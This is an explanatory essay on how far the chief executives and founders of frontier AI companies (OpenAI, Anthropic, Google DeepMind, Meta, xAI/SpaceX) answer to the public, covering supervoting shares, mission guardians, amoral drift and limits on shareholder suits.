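# The accountability of frontier AI chief executives to the public, and founders' power to override stated missions

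## Who runs an AI company, and what would it mean for its chief executive to answer to the public?

The most capable AI systems, often called frontier models, come mainly from a small group of American companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind (part of Alphabet, Google's parent company), Meta, and xAI, which since February 2026 has belonged to Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX. Several of them say that they exist to benefit humanity. A few founders and chief executives decide what that means in practice when they choose which systems to build, how long to test them and when to release them. These people are accountable to the public if someone outside the company can make them explain such choices and can act if the explanation is poor. Whether anyone can do so depends on company law, charity law and who holds the votes.

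A company's stated mission is the social purpose it declares in its charter or its public documents. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) compares the missions of three of the companies, which are worded very similarly. Google DeepMind's is "to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity". OpenAI's charter, a statement of principles on its website, includes the sentence "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". Anthropic pledges to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity".

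The wordings are similar, but the documents differ in legal weight. Google DeepMind's sentence is from the "About" page of its website. Anthropic's is in its certificate of incorporation, the founding document a company files with the state. OpenAI's uses the legal term "fiduciary duty," which means the duty of care and loyalty that directors owe to a company and its shareholders, but using the term on a web page does not give humanity a claim in court.

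### From the shareholders to the chief executive

In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the board of directors. The board appoints and supervises the chief executive, and can dismiss them. The chief executive hires the other managers and runs the business. Anthropic described this structure when it introduced its own departure from it, and pointed out that only stockholders have the right to elect, remove and sue directors. Lawyers disagree about how far directors may put other people's interests first, but Anthropic's view was that either way, the main mechanisms of company law all push directors towards stockholders' financial interests.

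The chief executive holds a large share of this power because boards meet only occasionally. At OpenAI, for example, an internal group assesses a new model's risks and recommends safeguards, and then chief executive Sam Altman or a designee normally decides whether the model is safe enough to release (Stokel-Walker, *As Anthropic Goes Public*, 2026). A committee of OpenAI's nonprofit can still halt the release.

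A founder can be a company's chief executive, chair its board and control most of its shareholder votes at the same time. Founders begin with all the shares and sell many of them to raise money, so their votes would normally shrink along with their ownership. Supervoting shares, which carry more votes than ordinary ones, prevent that. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder, is its chief executive and the chairman of its board. According to Meta's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026), the document sent to shareholders before their annual meeting, he held 60.8% of the votes in April 2026, with about 13% of the shares. Meta's executives serve at the discretion of the board, but Zuckerberg has enough votes to replace its directors.

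Musk's position at SpaceX is even stronger. SpaceX confirmed in the draft prospectus for its stock market listing, *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), that it had acquired xAI and expected Musk to hold about 82.4% of the votes after the listing. He is founder, chairman, chief executive and chief technical officer. The Council of Institutional Investors, an association of pension funds and other large investors, objected in a letter to Musk and his board, *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026). The council noted that only the holders of the supervoting shares, which Musk controls, could remove him from his posts.

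At Alphabet, different people hold voting control and the chief executive's job. The founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, sit on the board and had 27.4% and 25.3% of the votes in April 2026, according to Alphabet's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026). The chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had less than 1%. Under Alphabet's *Corporate Governance Guidelines*, a director needs a majority of the voting power present at the meeting, so Page and Brin can decide an election if they vote together, but neither can alone. The board can dismiss Pichai, as in the textbook case, but Page and Brin, rather than thousands of investors, have the final say on who sits on it. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, is a division head one level below Pichai.

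### Companies with a mission guardian

OpenAI and Anthropic have altered the chain, and explaining how requires three terms. A nonprofit is an organisation without owners that must use its money for the purposes in its charter and may not pay out profits. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns, the interests of the people the company affects and a public benefit named in its charter. A mission guardian is a person or body, not chosen by a for-profit company's investors, that has power over the company in order to protect its mission.

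OpenAI started as a nonprofit in 2015. In October 2025 it turned its business into a public benefit corporation overseen by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation owns 26% of the company but appoints and removes every director. At the end of 2025, its shares and rights to further shares were worth about $167 billion (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*, 2026). Altman co-founded OpenAI and is its chief executive, but unlike Zuckerberg, he has no block of votes that would let him choose the board.

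Anthropic, which listed on the stock market in November 2026, divides control between a trust and its founders. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, elects four of the seven directors. The seven co-founders jointly own a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the choice of the other three directors. Buyers of the ordinary shares get little say. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes the company's warning that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, was already a director before the listing, as was his sister Daniela (*Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops, 2026), but he is only one of the seven founders who decide how to vote the special share.

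| Company | Legal form | Main holder of control | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet (Google DeepMind) | Conventional for-profit corporation | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, with 52.7% of votes between them | Alphabet, April 2026 |
| Meta | Conventional for-profit corporation | Mark Zuckerberg, with 60.8% of votes | Meta, April 2026 |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Conventional for-profit corporation | Elon Musk, with about 82.4% of votes expected after listing | SpaceX, June 2026 |
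| OpenAI | Public benefit corporation | OpenAI Foundation, which appoints and removes all directors | Stokel-Walker, November 2026 |
| Anthropic | Public benefit corporation | Divided: the trust elects four of seven directors, and the co-founders hold 50.1% of votes on general matters | Stokel-Walker, November 2026 |

Stock exchange rules do little to separate these cases. Nasdaq exempts a "controlled company" from some requirements on independent directors, and SpaceX qualifies because of Musk's votes. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power over its board, and it used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president, on the committee that deals with board nominations. The rules therefore put a founder with most of the votes in the same category as a trust with no financial stake, even though the trust is meant to provide the kind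 of check that such a founder might need.

### The four parts of accountability

A person is accountable, in the sense used here, when they must explain their conduct to someone who has a standard to judge it by, the information to do so and the power to impose a consequence. This meaning is stricter and more useful here than the common one, which is often little more than "responsible" or "under scrutiny". If there is no such judge, or the judge lacks the standard, the information or the power, the person can ignore whatever publicity or good intentions remain.

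A health minister in a parliamentary democracy answers to parliament and, through it, to the voters. Both can judge the minister by the law, the budget and the programme on which the government won office. Members of parliament ask questions, auditors check the accounts, and journalists investigate. If the answers are bad, the prime minister can dismiss the minister, parliament can bring down the government, and voters can vote it out. This often works poorly, since voters get one choice every few years and must use it to judge everything at once. But there are standards, scrutiny and ways to remove the minister, and the public or its representatives do the judging.

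The head of an ordinary listed company may well face stricter accountability than the minister does, but to the board and shareholders, and for financial results. These results are measurable, and securities law obliges the company to publish audited accounts. Directors can cut the chief executive's pay or find a replacement, and shareholders can vote out the directors or sell their shares. Somebody who lives beside the company's factory has none of these powers and relies on regulators, courts and newspapers, which can be a serious constraint. But regulators and courts enforce particular rules about pollution, fraud or dangerous products, and do not assess whether the company has done good in the world.

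Accountability to the public is weak at every point for the head of an AI company who has promised to benefit humanity. No one votes on the chief executive on humanity's behalf, though the guardians at OpenAI and Anthropic are meant as a substitute. The standard is vague, since two sensible people can disagree about whether releasing a powerful model this month benefits humanity, and no auditor can settle the question. Information is also patchy. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, said it is hard to tell how well such companies are governed because they are "not required to make very much public". O'Brien reported in *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026) that OpenAI had not disclosed how much money it was making when it filed confidential papers for a possible listing in June 2026. A listing forces a company to reveal more, but mostly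 what investors need to know. Customers can leave and governments can pass laws, but members of the public cannot remove the chief executive.

Stronger shareholders would fill only part of the gap, as the letter to SpaceX shows. The Council of Institutional Investors represents a sizable part of the American public, since its members include public pension funds with more than 15 million participants. It asked for one vote per share, a board with a substantial majority of independent directors and access to the courts for investors. Those changes would make Musk more answerable to the people who supply the capital. But the funds' legal duty is to protect retirement savings, so someone without shares who was harmed by an xAI product would gain a remedy only if the harm also worried investors.

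Stronger shareholders could even work against a mission by punishing a chief executive who gave up profit for it. KSL reports that Anthropic has shielded itself from investor pressure so that it can pursue what it regards as best for humanity. This reasoning has some merit, but a founder whom investors cannot dismiss is as free to drop an expensive promise as to keep it.

Anthropic itself has made a good case for why the head of an AI company should answer to the public when the head of an appliance maker does not. The case is based on externalities, the costs and benefits that a transaction has for people who took no part in it. Customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with a company over prices and terms, but the general public has no contract with it and cannot charge for the risks it bears. With most products these effects are modest or already adequately regulated. Anthropic expected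 AI's externalities to be extraordinarily large, from threats to national security to great gains in health, and thought that law and social norms had not kept up. It also held that public benefit and commercial success agree in most daily decisions. If so, accountability to the public matters most in the few high-stakes decisions where they conflict.

### Three ways to override a mission

Overriding a mission means acting against it, rewriting it, or removing the people or rules that protect it. These actions require different powers, and outsiders are much more likely to notice some than others.

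Acting against the mission is the form of override that takes the least power. A chief executive can release a system too early or cut the safety research budget without holding a shareholder vote or amending any document. This form is also the hardest to prove, because an executive can present almost any commercial decision as serving the mission. Anthropic, for example, has argued that useful safety research depends on building frontier models and that commercial success helps pay for them. That may well be true, but it means that an outsider who watches the company race to release a new model cannot tell from the release alone whether its leaders are pursuing the mission or abandoning it.

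How hard it is to change a company's mission depends on where it is written. Managers can quickly change a mission stated only on a website. A Delaware company ordinarily needs board approval and a shareholder vote to amend its certificate of incorporation, and it must file the amendment with the state, which leaves a record. A founder with most of the votes can decide the shareholder vote alone unless another shareholder has a veto.

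Removing a mission's protectors leaves its wording intact but takes away whoever might insist on it. Directors can lose their seats, and a guardian can lose its powers or cease to exist. The motives in such cases are often unclear. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, employees revolted and investors pressed for his return. He was back within days, and most of the directors who had voted him out left. Stokel-Walker recounts that an independent review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to worries about AI safety, so it is debatable whether the mission was at stake. But the directors who left lost the power to judge him. At Meta and SpaceX, a founder would have no mission guardian to remove.

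## Why do critics say that AI chief executives escape accountability for their social goals?

Amodei and Altman have both conceded part of the critics' case. In a CBS interview broadcast in November 2025, Anderson Cooper asked Amodei who had elected him and Altman. "No one. Honestly, no one," Amodei replied (Fortune, 2025). CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* quotes him as "deeply uncomfortable" that a few companies and a few people make decisions about AI. Two months earlier, Altman had told Tucker Carlson that he and OpenAI's board have the final say on ChatGPT's rules of behaviour. "The person you should hold accountable is me," he said, according to another Fortune article (2025). By August 2026 he was worrying publicly that a handful of companies or people could end up controlling AI, as SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears* (2026)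 reported.

Such candour does not make either man accountable. Altman invited the public to hold him to account, but the power to dismiss him belongs to OpenAI's directors. Some in Silicon Valley suspect Amodei of exaggerating AI's risks to help Anthropic's reputation and business, a charge he rejects.

The complaint sharpened in October 2026, when Altman told Politico that people should accept "some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"* that Altman would not give up those benefits for a promise of no hacks, scams or misuse, and that he expected people to do far more good than bad with AI. He excluded the worst risks, such as a serious loss of control to AI, from the harms people should accept. His position is respectable, since every country that permits cars accepts some road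 deaths, but legislatures set the speed limits. Austin (2026) objected on this ground in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that "nobody elected Altman to make that choice."

Torres (2026), in *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, accuses the companies of deploying extremely dangerous technology without the people's consent. According to Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Amodei wrote in November 2026 that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, replied that "no one voted for this" and that building machines to replace people is incompatible with a democratic approach.

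Critics who object that no one elected AI chief executives also have to show that the usual substitutes for a vote, such as lawsuits, shareholders and boards, fail when the promise is a social one. The lack of an election is not enough by itself, because no one voted for the smartphone either, and few people think its makers needed a mandate. The critics' argument has five premises, which support different conclusions.

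| Premise | What follows if it is true |
|---|---|
| The mission is too vague to breach | A court cannot find that a chief executive broke it |
| The people it should benefit cannot sue | The public depends on someone else to act for it |
| Investors and staff, who can act, gain from growth | They will seldom use their power for the mission when it costs them money |
| Outsiders lack information | Even a determined critic learns of a breach late or never |
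| The chief executive influences who sits on the board | The directors are poor judges of the person they supervise |

None of this would show that any executive has betrayed a mission. It would show that if one did, probably nobody would stop it.

### A promise that no one can enforce

The critics' core argument is that no one can effectively enforce a social purpose in a traditional company. Roberto Tallarita, a law professor, made this argument in a 2024 ProMarket essay prompted by Musk's suit against OpenAI. Boards often proclaim their social responsibility, he wrote, but there is no mechanism for holding them to it, and investors press them to put profit first.

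A better contract would not fully solve the problem, because no drafter can specify in advance whom to appoint as chief executive, when to dismiss them, or how to weigh business against social needs in unforeseen situations. OpenAI's founding certificate committed it to share its technology openly "for the public benefit when applicable". Tallarita asks who decides when that is, and the answer is the board. A careful donor could insist on tighter terms, such as prohibiting the company from licensing its technology to for-profit firms or granting stock options to executives. But very tight restrictions on a board may be legally invalid, and a company that accepted them would struggle to compete. If OpenAI's donors had obtained a ban on commercial licences in 2015, it might well have blocked the partnership with Microsoft, and the board would still have had to decide how long to test a model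 in 2026.

The board therefore keeps its discretion, and several AI companies have tried to protect it from investors' influence. OpenAI put a nonprofit in charge, Anthropic created its trust, and Google bought DeepMind in 2014 on the condition that an independent ethics board would oversee its most advanced work. Tallarita doubts that these protections can last, because AI companies need enormous sums and investors want control rights in return. His more important objection is that even if they last, they remove a pressure on the board without adding anyone to make sure it keeps to the mission.

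*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, cites Anthropic's legal advisers as saying that both the company and groups of large, long-standing stockholders can sue to enforce the terms of Anthropic's trust. Stockholders may well sue trustees who damage the company. But the chapter argues that they are unlikely to sue trustees who let it pursue an unsafe but profitable strategy, which is the failure the trust exists to prevent.

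Defenders of the executives can fairly answer that vague duties are normal in public life. A health minister's duty to promote the nation's health is hardly more precise than a promise to benefit humanity, but a prime minister can dismiss the minister for poor judgement without proving a breach of duty. Vagueness is a serious obstacle for a court, which needs a standard before it can find a violation, and a much smaller one for someone who can dismiss at will. The critics' premise therefore holds for courts, but whether a chief executive escapes judgement altogether depends on whether the people who can dismiss them are willing to do so.

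### Who can go to court

OpenAI's mission is to benefit all of humanity, but the public cannot sue to enforce it. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* explains that public benefit corporation law gives no right to sue to the customers, communities and others whose interests directors are supposed to balance. Typically, only a nonprofit's directors and the state attorney general can sue over a breach of fiduciary duty, and Tallarita thinks attorneys general are too busy and understaffed to police nonprofits. Musk, an early donor to OpenAI, tried to make up for this lack of enforcement with his own suit.

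There are good reasons to limit who can sue an AI company over its mission. If anyone affected by AI could sue, a competitor could find a plaintiff to challenge every new model, and judges would end up deciding release dates. Leaving enforcement to a public official avoids that, but it means relying on one office with many other duties.

The best reply to the critics is that people can sue without relying on a company's mission. Someone injured by an AI product can bring an ordinary claim for negligence or a defective product. Such suits can cost a company a lot of money and force it to hand over internal documents, which gives a chief executive who expects them a reason to be careful. But the plaintiff must show that the company wrongfully harmed them. If a company releases a model that slightly raises the chance of a catastrophe for everyone, no one has an injury to sue over until the catastrophe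 happens, and afterwards damages may be of little use. Injury law therefore covers many of the everyday harms that Altman was prepared to accept, but few of the extreme risks that led these companies to adopt missions, so the critics' premise holds for those risks.

### Amoral drift

Critics say that AI chief executives escape accountability for their social goals because investors and employees, who have far more power over them than the public has, get richer as the company grows. In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, the economists Hart and Zingales (2017) called a company's tendency to shed its social commitments under such conditions "amoral drift". *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* credits Tallarita with first applying the idea to AI companies.

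The original theory concerns a listed company that has many small shareholders and gives up some profit to avoid polluting. A bidder offers to buy everyone's shares at a premium, planning to recover the cost by polluting. Many of the shareholders dislike pollution, but each holds too few shares to affect the result, so they do not feel responsible for it. They sell, and the bidder wins. Directors who see this coming let the company pollute, because otherwise they would lose it to someone who will. Drift can happen even without a bidder, since directors tend to believe, mistakenly in Hart and Zingales's view, that they have a legal duty to maximise shareholder value.

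This mechanism has little force at the companies discussed here because a hostile bidder could not win control of any of them by buying ordinary shares. The Harvard chapter accepts that OpenAI and Anthropic have guarded themselves against shareholders, but argues that the greater danger comes from "superstakeholders," employees and suppliers who hold large stakes in the company's future profits and whom the company cannot easily replace.

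When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, staff and Microsoft had both a financial reason to want him back and the means to insist on it. Employees on a plain salary usually prefer a cautious employer, since they lose their jobs if a gamble fails and gain little if it succeeds, but owning shares gives them a reason to favour risk. In February 2024 OpenAI's staff could sell shares at a price that valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. Skilled AI developers can also find another job quickly, which removes much of the remaining risk. Microsoft had invested in OpenAI and supplied its computing power, and Altman once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be effectively paralysed if Microsoft cut it off from its servers.

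The chapter describes its account of those days as partly speculative. OpenAI's employees may simply have trusted Altman more than they trusted the directors, which would have led to much the same behaviour. Well-paid employees also don't always choose money. Amodei left OpenAI with six colleagues in 2021 to found Anthropic because, they say, they wanted a different approach to developing safer AI. OpenAI lost a group of senior people to a rival that was worth $183 billion by November 2025, according to CBS News.

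But departures are an awkward way to enforce a mission, because they remove the people most likely to object, and in this case they also added another company to the race. Amoral drift is best understood as a tendency that principled employees can slow, and it should be strongest where keeping the mission requires giving up the most. The premise that insiders gain from growth still holds if drift is understood this way.

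### Founder control as a shield

If investors and staff pull a company towards profit, a founder they cannot remove might be the mission's best protection. According to the Harvard chapter, Hart and Zingales themselves list shares with unequal votes among the ways a founder could keep a company "clean". Some academics also defend founders' control on other grounds. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024) attributes the spread of founder-dominated companies to growing private funding and Google's successful 2004 stock market listing. The listing showed that investors would buy shares with weaker voting rights.

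The leading defence of founder control comes from the law professors Goshen and Hamdani, in *Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision* (2016). They argue that investors often cannot tell whether a company is doing badly because its founder is incompetent or because a good plan needs more time. Investors want control so that they can stop a bad founder, while founders want it so that nobody stops a good plan too early. Henry Ford lost his first two car companies in disputes with investors who wanted to start production while he was still perfecting the design. He insisted on keeping control of the third, the Ford Motor Company, which became one of the most successful businesses in history. Goshen and Hamdani do not claim that founders are always right. The investors who replaced Ford at his second company renamed it Cadillac, and it also succeeded.

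Goshen and Hamdani's theory cannot be applied to Anthropic or OpenAI simply by substituting their names for Ford's. They use "idiosyncratic vision" to mean a business strategy that the founder sincerely believes will earn above-market returns, which all shareholders will then share in proportion to their holdings. A social mission that reduces profits does not fit this definition. They also expressly distinguish such a vision from the pride, fame or political power that a founder alone may gain from an idea. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Rethinking Control in American Corporate Governance* (2025) describes the corresponding danger that a founder may pursue a costly vision that adds to their personal impact while exposing the company to excessive risk.

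Hart and Zingales's model is a better fit, because it deals directly with the choice between profit and harm to others. A founder in full control chooses between a clean action, which does no damage, and a dirty one, which earns more but does damage worth *d*. The founder gives social harm a weight λ between 0 (complete indifference) and 1 (as much concern as for their own money). Writing π for profit, the founder acts cleanly only if

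λ > (π_dirty − π_clean) / *d*

Suppose the dirty action earns an extra $1 billion and does $4 billion of damage. Society would be $3 billion better off with the clean one. The threshold is one quarter, so a founder with a weight of 0.3 chooses the clean action and a founder with a weight of 0.2 chooses the dirty one.

A founder's control protects a mission only to the extent that the founder cares about it, which outsiders cannot observe. With AI, they cannot observe the damage either. In the model, the damage (*d*) is a known sum of money, but a chief executive deciding whether to release an AI system has to estimate the probability and scale of harms that may never have occurred before. A founder who cares a great deal about humanity could still release a dangerous system after underestimating *d*. Hart and Zingales also note that every founder eventually loses control, and a successor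 may care more or less about the mission (a different λ).

The defence succeeds against critics who complain both that investors corrupt AI companies and that founders are too well protected from investors, because those critics need to say who should have the power instead. But it does not show that founders are accountable. Investors may judge founders by the wrong standard, but the defence doesn't put anyone else in a position to judge them.

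### What outsiders know and who sits on the board

Shortly before releasing a new model in September 2026, Altman told Axios (2026) that OpenAI would soon have far more capable systems, and asked people to "take our word for it". The public had little alternative. Amodei similarly told CBS in November 2025 that people can verify some of Anthropic's safety claims now, while others will depend on the future. At the time, Congress had passed no law requiring companies to test the safety of commercial AI.

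Of the five premises, the one about information has weakened the most since then. In September 2026 Altman said that OpenAI would give outside testers the same access as its own staff. Stanciuc reported that OpenAI and three other AI companies were due to testify under oath before the New York City Council in October. Litigation has made internal documents public, including an old slide, quoted by Lovely, in which Anthropic described its vision of a better world as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Journalists have also examined the executives personally, and Mother Jones (2026) wrote in April that some of Altman's former colleagues consider him a compulsive liar.

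These disclosures have limits. A company that voluntarily lets in testers can usually set the terms, and the slide was several years old when it became public. Bad press has also done little visible damage to Altman's position, as he was still running OpenAI at the end of November. Outsiders now have more information than Tallarita's 2024 essay assumed, but more often lack the power to act on it.

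The critics' premise about the board is true at Meta and SpaceX, where the chief executive has enough votes to choose the directors. As a claim about formal powers, it is false at Alphabet and OpenAI, and partly true at Anthropic, where Amodei and his co-founders control the vote for a minority of board seats.

Chief executives may not need formal powers to escape accountability, however. *Superstar CEOs and Corporate Law* (2023) examines chief executives whom people regard as uniquely valuable to their companies, and finds that they have significant power over boards even without formal influence over who becomes a director. A board that believes its chief executive is irreplaceable will hesitate to oppose them. This power is less secure than a majority of votes because it can vanish when the business does badly. But because it depends on business results, a star who makes the company richer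 while neglecting the mission may keep it for a long time. Altman and Amodei plausibly have this informal power too.

### Pressure from outside the company

Customers and governments can hurt an AI company without owning shares or sitting on its board. In late 2025, about 80% of Anthropic's revenue came from some 300,000 business customers, which could switch to another provider after a serious failure. These businesses are likely to judge strictly whether a product works and keeps their data safe, but they have much less reason to leave over a risk that falls mainly on other people.

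The American government, which is supposed to protect the public, became much more active on AI in 2026. According to Austin, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, opened an industry-wide investigation into AI's potential harms to consumers. In late September the heads of the leading companies signed a White House accord on safety, but it is voluntary and only "morally binding". OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are also setting up a joint body to coordinate tests and incident reports, modelled on the organisation through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. Austin points out that the new body has no government supervisor, unlike the brokers' organisation.

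The reply that regulators exert real pressure is therefore correct, but that pressure need not favour the mission. Weeks before the accord, President Trump warned that any AI company trying to hold back development would face the government's "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power". A chief executive who concluded that humanity would benefit from a delay might have had more to fear from the government than one who pressed ahead. In a poll that Austin cites, however, 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards even if these slowed AI development.

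Political power can extend to the choice of a company's chief executive. In November 2026 Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that AI companies use, reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive after Trump phoned into a board meeting. Trump said afterwards that he had "made the deal" and that stock prices had "probably" been his motive. In the German Marshall Fund's *Governance of One, Accountability for None*, Josh Rudolph complains that one man overrode the independent judgement of board members and the concerns of senior officials. Although Trump, unlike Altman or Amodei, had won an election, the public had no more say in the result than if the board had decided alone. Congress scheduled hearings in response, and California's attorney general served Nvidia with a subpoena. Rudolph would judge these inquiries by whether they uncover facts of public concern, including any financial interests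 that officials put ahead of national security.

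## What can a founder decide with a majority of the votes?

A founder with more than half of a company's votes can choose its directors, and through them influence almost everything the company does. Few founders of very large companies still own half of the shares, so most who have a majority of the votes have it through supervoting shares.

Suppose a company has 1,000 shares and its founder owns 100 of them. If every share carries one vote, the founder has 10% of the votes and needs the support of many other shareholders to win a vote. If the founder's shares carry ten votes each and the other 900 carry one each, the founder has 1,000 of the 1,900 votes, or 52.6%. The founder still has only 10% of the equity, the claim on the company's profits and value.

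More generally, a founder who owns a fraction *f* of the shares, with *k* votes each against everyone else's one, has this portion of the votes:

*kf* / (*kf* + 1 − *f*)

If a founder's shares carry *k* votes each and all other shares carry one, the founder has a majority of the votes when their fraction of the shares, *f*, is greater than 1/(*k* + 1). At ten votes per share, that is just over one eleventh of the shares, or about 9.1%.

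A founder this close to the threshold can easily lose the majority. Supervoting shares usually turn into ordinary ones when their owner sells them. If the founder in the example sells ten shares, the founder keeps 900 of 1,810 votes, or 49.7%. If the company instead issues 100 new ordinary shares to raise money or pay staff, the founder drops to exactly half. Alphabet has a class of shares with no votes, which it can issue without reducing its founders' share of the vote. Anthropic fixed its founders' joint vote at 50.1%.

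When other early owners sell, the founder's share of the votes can rise. Suppose a colleague of the founder holds 50 supervoting shares, with ten votes each, and outsiders hold the other 850 shares, with one vote each. The founder then has 1,000 votes out of 2,350, or 42.6%. Once the colleague sells, those 50 shares carry one vote each, and the founder has 52.6% without buying any shares. SpaceX's supervoting shares convert in this way, and Sen, Kerber and McGee report that only Musk, his family and "certain entities" may receive new ones.

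### What the votes decide

Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware. Delaware law divides power between shareholders and directors roughly as follows, though a company's charter can change some of these rules.

| Decision | Who must agree | Position of a founder with most of the votes |
|---|---|---|
| Electing and removing directors | Shareholders | Decides alone |
| Merging with another company | The board, then shareholders | Can block it, but needs the board to approve it |
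| Amending the charter | The board, then shareholders | Can block it, but needs the board to propose it |
| Moving the legal home to another state | The board, then shareholders | Can block it, but needs the board to propose it |
| Appointing and dismissing the chief executive | The board | Has no direct say, but can replace the directors |
| Budgets, research and product releases | The board and the managers it appoints | Has no direct say, but can replace the directors |

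Requiring the board's consent does little to limit a founder in practice, because the founder can replace directors who withhold it. Replacing them takes time, though, and they can object on the record. Courts can also stop some uses of a majority, such as a merger that enriches the founder at other shareholders' expense.

Votes alone do not let anyone run the company. Page and Brin's shares do not entitle them to order Pichai to delay a Google model, although he will probably listen to them because their votes elect the board. Zuckerberg and Musk can give such orders themselves because each is chief executive as well as controlling founder. They can use their powers as managers to act against a stated mission, and their votes protect them from directors who might object.

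### Meta and Alphabet

Zuckerberg holds 60.8% of Meta's votes, but his share of the votes at the annual meeting on 27 May 2026 was higher because some other shareholders did not vote. According to Meta, about 1,758 million ordinary shares and 342 million supervoting shares took part. Zuckerberg owns nearly all the supervoting shares, which carry ten votes each and supplied about 3.4 billion of the 5.2 billion votes present, or 66%.

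A proposal at Meta's annual meeting to give every share an equal vote won 26.5% of the vote, according to *Meta AGM Results*, in the newsletter corpgov. If Zuckerberg cast all his votes against it, more than three quarters of the other votes were in favour. John Elkann won his seat on the board with 82.7%, but if Zuckerberg supported him, at most about half of the other votes were for him.

Outsiders must do this subtraction themselves because Meta publishes only combined totals. Railpen's *Pre-Declaration* (2026), a statement by a British pension investor before the meeting, argued that companies with unequal votes should report the results for each class of share. A proposal to do this won 20.1% of the vote. Publishing the figures would have shown how many of the other investors disagreed with Zuckerberg, without reducing his power.

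At Alphabet's meeting on 5 June, shareholders approved everything the board put forward and rejected all ten shareholder proposals. One of the ten, which would have given all shares equal votes, won 31% of the total vote and an estimated 96% of the votes not held by insiders. Page and Brin together control 52.7% of the votes, enough to defeat it on their own.

Page and Brin's control is less secure than Zuckerberg's because it depends on the two of them agreeing. If they fell out over the direction of Google DeepMind, the holders of the other 47.3% of the votes would decide who won. Neither founder could then count on keeping a sympathetic board, and both would have a reason to explain themselves to other investors.

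### SpaceX and the power to remove Musk

SpaceX has given Musk more protection than a majority of the votes would provide. Under a provision of the company's prospectus, quoted in the website article *Reading SpaceX's S-1* (2026), Musk can be removed from the board, or as chief executive and chairman, only if the holders of most of the Class B votes approve. Class B shares carry ten votes each, and their holders vote on his removal separately from other shareholders. Whitehead and Nash (2026), in *The resignation of Jensen Huang marks the end of an era*, put Musk's share of Class B at about 91.6%.

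SpaceX's directors cannot dismiss Musk, even temporarily. Lucian Bebchuk, a Harvard law professor, called the provision "not common" because boards usually keep the formal power to remove a chief executive, according to the Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control*. Meta's directors could in principle dismiss Zuckerberg. To get his job back, he would have to use his votes to replace them, and the public would know that they had judged him unfit.

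The separate vote also means that Musk could keep his posts after losing his overall majority. In the earlier example, the founder who sold ten shares fell to 49.7% of all votes but still owned every supervoting share. Under SpaceX's rule, that founder still could not be removed. Musk is expected to hold about 82.4% of the votes after the listing, well above a majority.

Musk also owns far more of SpaceX than Zuckerberg does of Meta. Zuckerberg holds about 13% of the equity, while an early version of SpaceX's prospectus put Musk's stake at 42.5%, according to To Vima's *SpaceX IPO is designed to keep Musk in absolute control*. Musk would therefore bear a large part of any loss he caused SpaceX's shareholders, which gives him a financial reason to be careful with their money, but much less reason to avoid harm that xAI's products might do to other people.

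### Limits on suing SpaceX

Shareholders who cannot outvote a founder can usually still sue, but SpaceX has made that harder too. Consumer Finance Monitor's *SpaceX becomes the first major IPO issuer* (2026) lists seven restrictions, including a fixed choice of forum, waivers of jury trials and class actions, and arbitration under certain conditions. Arbitration sends a dispute to a private arbitrator instead of a court. Without class actions, which let many people with similar claims sue together, an investor who has lost a few thousand dollars will rarely find it worthwhile to bring a claim.

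According to The Texas Lawbook, SpaceX shareholders must arbitrate all claims under federal securities law, which covers matters such as misleading statements to investors. SpaceX warned in its prospectus that the restrictions might discourage litigation against the company and its directors and officers. The restrictions may also keep information from the public, since arbitration is usually confidential.

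A different rule applies to derivative suits, in which a shareholder sues on the company's behalf, typically because its directors or controlling shareholder have breached their duties to it. A company with a controlling founder should expect this kind of suit most. SpaceX allows derivative suits only from shareholders who own at least 3% of its stock, a stake very few investors could afford alone. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions* put the cost at roughly $37 billion, based on a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Whitehead and Nash, writing in November, put it at more than $50 billion.

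SpaceX can set this threshold because it moved its legal home from Delaware to Texas in 2024. Texas passed the law permitting the threshold a year later, so Musk cannot have moved the company to use that law. Still, a founder who controls the vote on a move has a large say in which legislature and courts will set the rules for suing that founder.

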